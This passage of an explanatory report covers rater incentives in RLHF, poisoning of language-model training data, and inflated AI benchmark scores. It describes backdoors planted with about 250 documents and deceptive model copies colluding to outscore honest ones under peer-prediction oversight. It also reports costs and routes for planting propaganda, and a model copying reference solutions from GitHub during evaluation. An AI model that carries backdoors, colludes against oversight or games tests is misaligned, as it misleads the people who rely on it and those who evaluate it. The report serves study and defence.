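Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks in a footnote as "very wasteful of effort". Gao and colleagues differ partly because they have in mind grades and points, which a teacher can hand out freely. A company can't easily fine a crowd worker ten dollars for a bad label, so it has to lower the stakes and check more. Spot checks still look like the better choice for most data buyers, who usually employ some experts anyway. Unlike easy planted questions, random checks also cover the difficult items, where careless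 and careful workers are most likely to differ. Dasgupta and Ghosh themselves show that a small chance of a trusted rater on each item, even an unidentified one, removes essentially all the bad equilibria from their scheme. Their proof, though, doesn't allow for a shared signal that workers can get with little effort, such as a chatbot's answer.

Experiments haven't shown how often raters collude in practice. Gao and colleagues cite three studies of peer prediction in which people reported truthfully and one in which they settled on uninformative answers. Shnayder and colleagues note that one of the favourable studies offered many possible answers, which made it harder for people to coordinate. The spot-check system has had a longer trial. Two of its designers used it for three years in a large university class and reported that it worked well.

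### Raters who want to change the model

All of these schemes assume that raters care only about their pay. Shnayder and colleagues explicitly exclude the case of someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it customers. People who rate a chatbot's answers may well care what it later tells millions of users about politics or religion.

Raters have some power over a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of post-training that relies on people's comparisons of the model's answers. In the usual version, described in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the developer uses the combined rankings to train a second program, the reward model, which then scores answers in place of the raters.

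*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how a rater can gain by misreporting preferences. Answer A has half a unit of accuracy and half a unit of warmth, while answer B has three quarters of a unit of accuracy and no warmth. One rater values only accuracy and the other only warmth. If both are honest, A is worth a half to each of them, for a total of one, while B's total is three quarters, so the developer trains the model to give A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, by always choosing the colder of two equally accurate answers, the two raters' views on warmth cancel out, only accuracy counts, and B wins. The first rater's satisfaction rises from a half to three quarters, and the second's falls from a half to zero.

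Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are vulnerable to this kind of exaggeration, and that under one of them a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. Standard RLHF has a similar weakness. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), it implicitly combines preferences by something like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to how many others each voter ranks below it. Voters can manipulate a Borda count by ranking their favourite's strongest rival last.

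A strategyproof method makes honesty every rater's best choice, but it can leave raters much less satisfied on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with *k* raters, any such method will in some situations achieve at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction, however much data it has. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one voter or always choose between the same two options. The first kind of rule does badly if everyone else disagrees with that voter, and the second does badly if nobody likes either option. The 1/*k* limit is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

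The paper also proposes a way around the result, using medians. If three raters want a feature to have weights of 2, 5 and 9, and the last one claims to want 100, the average jumps from 5.3 to 35.7 but the median stays at 5. The method estimates how much each rater values each feature, takes the median for every feature, and chooses the model that does best under the most pessimistic estimates consistent with the data. A rater's potential gain from lying then shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* the number of comparisons per rater. With *k* raters, the model's shortfall from the best possible one is at most about √(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*), leaving aside constants and how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second, so ten times as many raters may need a hundred times as many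 comparisons each to keep the second term the same.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Each rater's satisfaction has to be a weighted sum of known features, and the developer has to be able to adjust each feature independently. The example of A and B violates the second assumption, because no available answer combines B's accuracy with A's warmth. Real reward models are neural networks with no such list of features, so the median is better seen as a promising idea than as a method that is ready to use.

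Other researchers have tried paying raters in ways that align their interests with the group's, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think this is often impractical. Payments and contracts don't work when the feedback comes from anonymous users. For that case, *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using known performance differences between models to decide whose preferences to keep and how much weight to give them.

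A rater may also have no honest answer to give. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many raters have no stable view on difficult moral questions and make one up when asked. In its experiments, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. No payment rule can elicit an opinion that the rater doesn't have, but the buyer could repeat some questions to find out which answers to distrust.

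### Using peer prediction on AI models

Some researchers now apply peer prediction to the models themselves. A developer who wants to know whether a strong model is telling the truth may have no stronger model or person to check it. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scores a model's answer by how much it helps a separate "expert" model predict another model's answer to the same question. The expert can be tiny because it only has to assign probabilities to text and doesn't have to know which answer is right.

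In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, favouring the answer in each pair with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well. Models used as direct judges did worse than chance at recognising deception by models five to twenty times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was over a hundredfold. Their explanation is that a weak expert can't work out the answer alone, so an honest hint helps it a lot and a false one does a lot of damage.

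The results are uneven, though. The scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics and biology (about 0.8), but there was almost no correlation in the humanities (0.02), and in general knowledge higher scores went with lower accuracy (−0.56). When Qiu and colleagues ran an honest and a deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44 to 81 per cent of questions, depending on the models involved.

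Collusion is also a problem here. With four copies of a model and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest copies outscored a single deceptive one, but two or three deceptive copies outscored the honest ones. The method held up better with a much smaller expert. The mathematical guarantee covers only a model that deceives alone, and models trained on similar data could easily make the same errors without colluding.

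The choice of expert can reverse the result. In a test on individual questions, peer-prediction scores correlated with correctness at 0.19 when the expert had 0.5 billion parameters and at −0.16 when it had 7 billion. Qiu and colleagues advise trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best one, so the method still needs a few checked items.

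## Can outsiders change a model by planting material in its training data?

Most of the text a language model learns from comes from people the developer never hired, so the developer can't withhold pay for careless work. Developers copy this text from the open web, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Many also train on users' ratings of answers and on datasets that strangers put together. Anyone who can publish a page, edit Wikipedia or rate a chatbot's answer therefore has a little influence over the model.

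Planting material in training data can be cheap. LAION-400M, a public set of captioned pictures, is distributed as a list of web addresses, and whoever owns an address can change the picture after the list is published. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of tampering with 0.01 per cent of the set, about 40,000 pictures, at about $60.

Planted material can reach a chatbot's answers through training, which takes months and leaves a lasting trace in the model, or through live search, when the chatbot looks up web pages while composing an answer. Material planted for search can appear in answers within hours, but the effect ends when the page disappears. People often call both "poisoning". Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page about being the best hot-dog eater in technology journalism. Less than 24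 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, since developers don't retrain their models overnight.

### Who does it, and why

Governments want chatbots to repeat their version of events. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) reports that Bloomberg obtained 73 documents from Russia's Social Design Agency, which is under US, British and EU sanctions. The documents describe plans for imitation Wikipedias and for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, meant to influence search engines and chatbots. At least three of the imitation Wikipedias went online before the hosting company blocked them.

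Companies want AI assistants to recommend them. Microsoft (2026) found that 31 companies had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, over 50 in total, to make the user's assistant remember the company as a trusted source. These instructions go into one user's saved memory, not into training data, but a company willing to use them would presumably also plant product reviews in training data.

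Some people plant material only to damage the models. Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, asks website owners to link to corrupted data so that AI companies' crawlers collect it. The data includes code with subtle errors, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. Futurism reports a claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies.

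Artists and publishers, finally, may alter their own work to stop developers from using it without permission.

### A count matters more than a percentage

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needed roughly the same number of planted documents for the small and large models they tested. Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would make large models safer because they train on more text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that in this case meant producing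 gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

Planting 250 documents worked at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but planting 100 did not work. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Model size | Training text | Documents needed if 0.1% were required | Documents that worked | Their share of the text |
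|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 250 | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. The attacker probably also benefits because the trigger appears nowhere else, so the model never learns a different response to it from the clean text. Collecting more data therefore doesn't protect the model, and it gives outsiders more places to plant material. The same pattern held in post-training, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

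Planted text can also shift a model's opinions, though these might be harder to plant because ordinary text is full of competing ones. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted short passages favouring Boeing over Airbus, Citroën over Renault and Pfizer over Moderna. When these made up 0.001 per cent of the training tokens, preference for the favoured brand rose by 3 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters and by 11 points in one with 1.3 billion. The larger model was trained on 20 times as much text, and so on 20 times as many planted tokens. With ten times the share, the small model was trained on half as many planted tokens as the large one, and its preference rose by 9.5 points. Here too, the amount of planted text seems to matter more than its share.

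Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, so they didn't test whether an outsider could get them there. They also didn't put the poisoned models through realistic post-training. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one may need more examples. Their largest model is small by the standards of the leading laboratories, and nobody has shown that 250 documents are still enough for a model many times its size.

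### Getting into the data, and staying there

Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment left on a web page would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl. They then simulated planted comments by replacing real comments in copies of the pages. About 72 per cent of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives a chance of roughly 0.13 per cent.

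At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the dataset, which automated commenting could do. The true number may be higher, because many sites block spam in ways that can't be seen in the archived pages. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13 per cent of documents is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, but the comparison is a little misleading because an attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach that share. Online adverts did not work as a way to plant text, because Common Crawl saves pages before the adverts load.

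Post-training removed much of the effect. When planted text made up 0.1 per cent of training tokens, it shifted brand preference by about 19 points in both the smallest and the largest model. Ordinary post-training reduced that shift to 7.4 points in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest. Other evidence on persistence is mixed. Souly and colleagues cite one study in which gibberish backdoors survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and another in which backdoors lasted better in larger models. In the second study, the researchers had added the backdoors after the first stage of training. Souly and colleagues' own backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

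### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of planting is Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024 and seems to have few human readers. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 per cent of the time (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*). The Decoder reports that this figure is based on 15 false stories.

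An academic team repeated the exercise a month later with four chatbots and 13 questions, five of them taken from NewsGuard. Their paper, *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. It also criticises NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for grouping answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

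Three more studies followed in 2026. The think tank Demos tested claims made by one sanctioned Russian organisation, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). In *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), GDI chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media didn't. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) used thousands of questions generated automatically from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

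| Study | Models | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 10 | not stated | 33% repeated false claims |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 4 | 416 | 5% supported false claims, 8% cited Pravda sites |
| Demos, via InternetUA | 5 | 3,000 | about 17% supported or amplified the claims |
| GDI | 2 | 256 | about 70% repeated contested claims |
| Greene and Shapiro | 5 | nearly 90,000 | under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

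Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of questions. GDI asked Mistral Large whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye, which GDI says had not happened and only Russian state-aligned sites had reported. The model answered yes, though across eight attempts at the same question its answers ranged from a flat yes to saying there was no evidence. GDI's 70 per cent also includes answers that repeated a claim with a warning. About 34 per cent of all Mistral Large's answers and 20 per cent of Claude Sonnet 5's presented a claim as true. Greene and Shapiro's lower figure better reflects what people see when they ask ordinary questions about the war, and their rate fell further when the questions didn't come from propaganda.

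The academic replication found 34 references to Pravda sites, almost all in response to very specific questions. It attributes them to "data voids", meaning topics on which reputable sources have published little. But a data void doesn't rule out manipulation, because anyone who invents a battle also creates a topic on which no reputable source has written. The replication acknowledges that voids can be artificial.

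Which sources chatbots cite is a separate question. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a think-tank memo, found that major chatbots cite propaganda aligned with America's adversaries in most answers about international conflicts. Greene and Shapiro found that models cite reliable news far more often than covert Kremlin sites. Both findings could be true, because one answer can cite several reliable sources and a state broadcaster.

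None of these audits shows that Pravda's articles changed a model through training. NewsGuard's summary refers to chatbots' "retrieved data", and GDI describes models searching for pages and reading them. Live search is also an easier target than training data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites an experiment on a system that looks up documents before answering. Planting five documents per question produced the attacker's answer over 90 per cent of the time.

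### State media in the training data

The evidence that propaganda affects training is stronger for ordinary state media, most of which was written without chatbots in mind. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open training dataset, with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. They found long shared passages in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language portion and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword.

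They then gave extra training to Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than before almost 80 per cent of the time. Other Chinese news on the same topics had a weaker effect. Unlike most of the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' study, this shift was still large after post-training, perhaps because the post-training was in English and the questions were in Chinese. The model had seen little Chinese before, so the same articles would probably have less effect on a model that already knew the language well.

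Commercial models can complete distinctive state-media phrases, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. Messing, a co-author, reports that newer models complete them more often. Many countries besides China have such material online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from FineWeb, a widely used collection of training text.

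### Artists against image models

Glaze and Nightshade are free tools that change a picture's pixels in ways people barely notice. Glaze makes it harder for an image model to copy an artist's style. Nightshade makes a model process the picture as something other than what its caption describes, so that training on the picture damages the model.

*Nightshade* (2023) presents the tool as a deterrent. A developer who ignores artists' requests to be left out of training data risks spoiling the model, and so has a reason to respect the requests or buy a licence. The paper argues that even if developers learned to detect the altered pictures, they would have to exclude those pictures from training, which is what the artists wanted.

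Other researchers have repeatedly broken these protections. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) bypassed Glaze partly by enlarging the pictures with another AI model, and found that version 2.0 did no better in a test on one artist's work. Glaze's developers released version 2.1 with more resistance to such methods, and *GLEAN* (2024) trained a removal tool on that version, with promising results. Foerster, Behrouzi and Rieger, in *LightShed*, detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures without flagging any clean ones. Their tool also removes the alteration, so a developer can still train on the picture. That undermines the argument that detection would be good enough for the artists.

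The artists are at a lasting disadvantage because they have to publish first. Once a developer has a copy, the artist can't update it, and the developer can wait for a better removal tool. Developers have the same advantage over someone planting propaganda, but only if they know what to look for.

### Defences

Provenance records show where each document came from and when the developer collected it. A developer can use them to drop a source that turns out to be bad, or to treat readers' comments with more suspicion than the article above them. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what visitors have added. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from its training data.

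Lists of bad sites don't catch copies on other sites, however. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents in Waight and colleagues' study came from known government or news sites. For *SWARM*, by Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), trained coders labelled 2,183 search results in nine languages. A blocklist missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda, because mainstream sites carried it too. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, those sites appeared in the results for one of 34 answers, down from 30. But the number of answers agreeing with the false claim hardly differed (10 against 13), and the sample was too small to show whether blocking helped.

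Filtering by content works better on nonsense than on opinions. Graf and colleagues' planted comments passed the quality filters nearly as often as real ones. Having a model rewrite the training text, as some developers do, removed gibberish attacks but left about two thirds of the planted claims intact. The best language model that Tonneau and colleagues tested for spotting propaganda reached an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 means catching every page that supports a propaganda claim, with no false alarms. Smaller models often mistook pages about a claim for pages that endorsed it.

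A developer can also limit how much text comes from any one source. The Pravda network had more than 190 sites when French investigators exposed it, so a cap of 1,000 articles per site would cut its 3.6 million articles to about 190,000. That would help against flooding, where the aim is to outnumber other accounts of an event, but not against a backdoor that needs 250 documents, especially if they are scattered over 250 sites.

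Licensing changes the incentives of suppliers who want to be paid. A publisher under contract has a reputation and future payments to lose, and an artist with a fair licence has no reason to use Nightshade. But tools for removing Nightshade weaken the artist's bargaining position, and fraud among paid data workers shows that payment doesn't guarantee good data. Licensing also doesn't deter a government that wants its text copied for free. Waight and colleagues note that good publishers are making their work harder to collect while governments give theirs away. If state media made up two documents in every hundred and half of the rest moved behind paywalls, its share would nearly double. Developers who want to avoid that have to pay for the good text, and even then they will probably keep using the open web. Common Crawl, for example, accounts for 97 per cent of the documents available for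 Dolma 3.

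## How can a developer raise a benchmark score without a better model?

Web crawls that collect planted propaganda also collect benchmark questions, often with the answers. A developer who trains on this data will report a score that is too high, perhaps without knowing it. Developers can also raise a score on purpose, and most ways to do this break no rules.

| Route | Example | Does it break a rule? |
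|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data include a benchmark's questions and answers | Only if deliberate |
| Training on the test task | The model practises on thousands of similar questions | No |
| Choosing the settings | The model gets five attempts at each task instead of one | Only if the evaluator fixes the settings or the developer misdescribes them |
| Choosing the benchmarks | An announcement leaves out the tests on which a rival leads | No |
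| Weak comparisons | The developer tunes its own setup and runs the rival's model on default settings | Only if the developer misdescribes the comparison |

These rules are mostly customs among researchers and conditions that individual evaluators set.

### Training on the questions

Researchers agree that test data should never be in the training set. Coding benchmarks are especially prone to this kind of contamination because evaluators usually take tasks from public software projects that developers also train models on.

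*BenchChecker* (2026) estimates how much contamination raises scores on two benchmarks made from real software bugs. Excluding contaminated cases lowered the scores of the ten best entries by up to 11.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9 per cent on Multi-SWE-bench. These drops are relative, so a score of 70 on SWE-bench Verified would fall to about 62 at worst. On that benchmark, the drop was above 20 per cent for problems rated at one to four hours' work and below 10 per cent for quicker ones, which makes sense because a good model can fix an easy bug whether or not it has seen the answer. The figures may overstate the effect of contamination, because the models might have solved some of the excluded tasks unaided.

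### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code as it was before the fix. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the bug is gone and everything else still works. Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems. In August 2024 it published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified, and developers soon quoted their scores on it in launch announcements.

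In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so the company asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It reviewed 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported.

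Reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 per cent). In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests covered extra work that the description didn't mention. For one of these problems, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, but the description given to the model covered only one. The remaining 5.1 per cent had other flaws.

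The 59.4 per cent applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. The 82 flawed problems make up 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, though the 362 unaudited problems could also contain flaws. If all 82 were impossible to solve honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84 per cent.

OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. They made up 6.2 per cent of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-month improvement in the best score. One task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that this parameter was added to Django, a web framework, around version 4.1. Knowledge of Django's history is useful in programming, but in this case it also revealed part of the hidden test.

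### How the contamination probe worked

To see how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, reference fix and tests, and had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce details from memory. GPT-5 could rewrite its questions, change the other model's general instructions, or supply the opening words of an answer for the model to continue.

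After every turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared, on a scale from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used what it had learned to adjust its next attempt. A second judge checked the cases rated "strong" for leaks, since an interrogator that knows the answer may reveal it. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

All three models could reproduce a reference fix or exact details for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, produced the corrected code and the line numbers where it belonged. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The evidence for GPT-5.2 is weaker, because the model was given a hint that the software shouldn't query a database when the username is missing, and most programmers could guess the fix from that. But GPT-5.2 also included a check for a missing password, which was in the real fix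 but not in the hint.

The probe is good evidence that these models were trained on some of the material. OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could reproduce, so the probe doesn't show which model's score benefited most. Training on an answer may also raise a model's score even if the model can't reproduce that answer.

### Two errors that can cancel out

Flawed tests mostly lower scores, while contamination raises them. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and 20 have hidden requirements that nobody could guess. Two models can each solve 80 per cent of fair tasks. The one with clean training data solves 64 of the 80 fair tasks and none of the unfair ones, so it scores 64. The other was trained on the answers to the 20 unfair tasks and reproduces 16 of them, so it scores 80.

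That 80 happens to match the model's success rate on fair tasks, while the honest model's 64 is too low. The two models are equally good, so the 16-point gap reflects no difference in ability. OpenAI found evidence of the same pattern, as models that had seen a problem during training were more likely to pass its underspecified tests.

### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI had built it from larger code changes in several programming languages, and its public part has 731 tasks. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete reference fix.

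OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after five months. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models went from solving 23.3 per cent of the benchmark's tasks to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken.

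If 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, a score of 80 per cent looks too high. A model with that score passed 587 tasks, but the agents found faults in all but 531. So even a model that solved every sound task must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or 105 by the engineers' count. Some broken tasks were easy to pass because their tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix was enough. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4 per cent of the tasks in the benchmark. On other broken tasks, a model might have guessed or remembered a requirement that the task didn't state, or looked up the answer.

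Scale AI has since repaired the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers spent 404 hours checking tasks that AI agents had flagged. Whenever they rewrote a task's instructions, another engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix had to solve it from the new text. The team repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Of these, 403 had faults that can make correct solutions fail, and 56 had faults that can make a task too easy. More than 220 of the 480 needed changes only to their grading files, and some of those changes were minor, so the 480 repairs and removals don't mean that two thirds of the original scores were wrong.

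Claude Opus 5 now solves 99.4 per cent of the 642 tasks remaining in SWE-Bench Pro. It is much newer than the models OpenAI first tested there, so repairs to the benchmark explain only part of the rise in scores. With scores this high, the benchmark can barely distinguish the best models, though the tested systems still score between 52.9 and 98 per cent on a subset of 51 hard tasks.

OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks from scratch. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which presents 100 such tasks, accepts that this helps with contamination but notes that the strongest agents already cluster at the top of other benchmarks with specially written tasks.

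### Who gains when a benchmark is retired

A developer also has a financial interest in which benchmarks stay in use. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 64.3 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 57.7, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in July, the same week it released GPT-5.6 Sol.

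Replacing one benchmark in an index can change the ranking. In June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a newer test, DeepSWE, in its index of coding agents. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and passed Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

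The audit may still be right despite this. Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark before OpenAI did, because some models were copying solutions. OpenAI had already retired a benchmark of its own, SWE-bench Verified. The strongest confirmation comes from Scale AI, which had good reason to defend its own benchmark but changed or removed more tasks than OpenAI had called broken.

Still, outsiders can't check OpenAI's verdict on each task. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) points out that the company published its findings from both audits but not the task labels. With those labels, anyone could recalculate the rankings using only the sound tasks. Ganhotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge signs of memorisation in notes to their launch announcements but keep reporting the scores.

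### Practising the kind of question

A developer can keep every test question out of the training data and still prepare the model for the test. Makers of training tasks often check them for copies of test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to find exact matches, near-duplicates and paraphrases. This kind of check can catch contamination, but a new task that exercises the same skill in the same format should pass it.

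Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured the effect of such preparation on 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, none of which had visibly gone through post-training. They compared models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to mention adding question-and-answer material to general training. They tested the models on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

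Newer models had often used more computing power, so the comparison had to allow for that. The researchers fitted the equation

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

where *A* is the model's accuracy and *C* is the computing power used to train it. The constant *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, *c* is the point at which models start to do better than that, and *α* is how fast accuracy then rises. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the average advantage of a newer model that used the same computing power. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

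They then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little, which closed almost all of the gap between them. The remaining gap was not statistically significant.

Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, giving this practice to only some of the older models reproduced the advantage that newer models had shown, and giving it to all of them removed the advantage. The second used two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, on which newer models had no apparent advantage. When the team rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice style, the advantage appeared. Memorising the questions would be unlikely to produce that pattern, so the newer models had probably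 become better at multiple choice.

The adjusted comparison is between models with equal computing power, so it doesn't mean that progress had stopped. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) extend the method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They argue that models should be given equal preparation by default before testing, because unequal preparation helps explain why benchmarks of similar skills rank models differently.

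*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares models that had extra training in mathematical reasoning with the original model, before and after preparing them for the benchmark. The preparation starts with one question whose answer is known. The model then practises on the benchmark's other questions without seeing the answers, and gets a reward when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. Before this preparation, the further-trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model led the original by an average of 27 points. Afterwards, the lead nearly vanished. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's answers and stayed ahead.

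### Prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget

A benchmark score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and decides when it must stop. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points without changing the model. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026, when Epoch AI upgraded its harness and raised the limits on how much text a model could process.

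Extra attempts can raise a score even more. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of solving each task on a single attempt. With five independent attempts, it has an 83 per cent chance of solving the task at least once, so a developer who counts any success can report 83 per cent instead of 30. If the software has to choose one of the five answers before grading, the gain will usually be smaller, but customers can get the same gain by paying for five attempts.

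Internet access is another setting that can raise a score. Dan and colleagues reviewed one leading model's results on the original SWE-Bench Pro and found that it had copied the reference solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had added 15.6 percentage points to its score.

Some choices that look suspicious, such as leaving out a few tasks, make little difference to a score. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Developers usually leave tasks out because they don't run reliably on their computers. Epoch AI excludes 16 for that reason and calculates that this could shift a score by at most 3.2 points. For GPT-5 Mini, the shift would have been 0.1 points.

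### Choosing what to publish

If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, and chance decides which one scores higher on each, each model will lead on about ten. Each developer can then publish a table of only the benchmarks its model won, and every score in it will be accurate.

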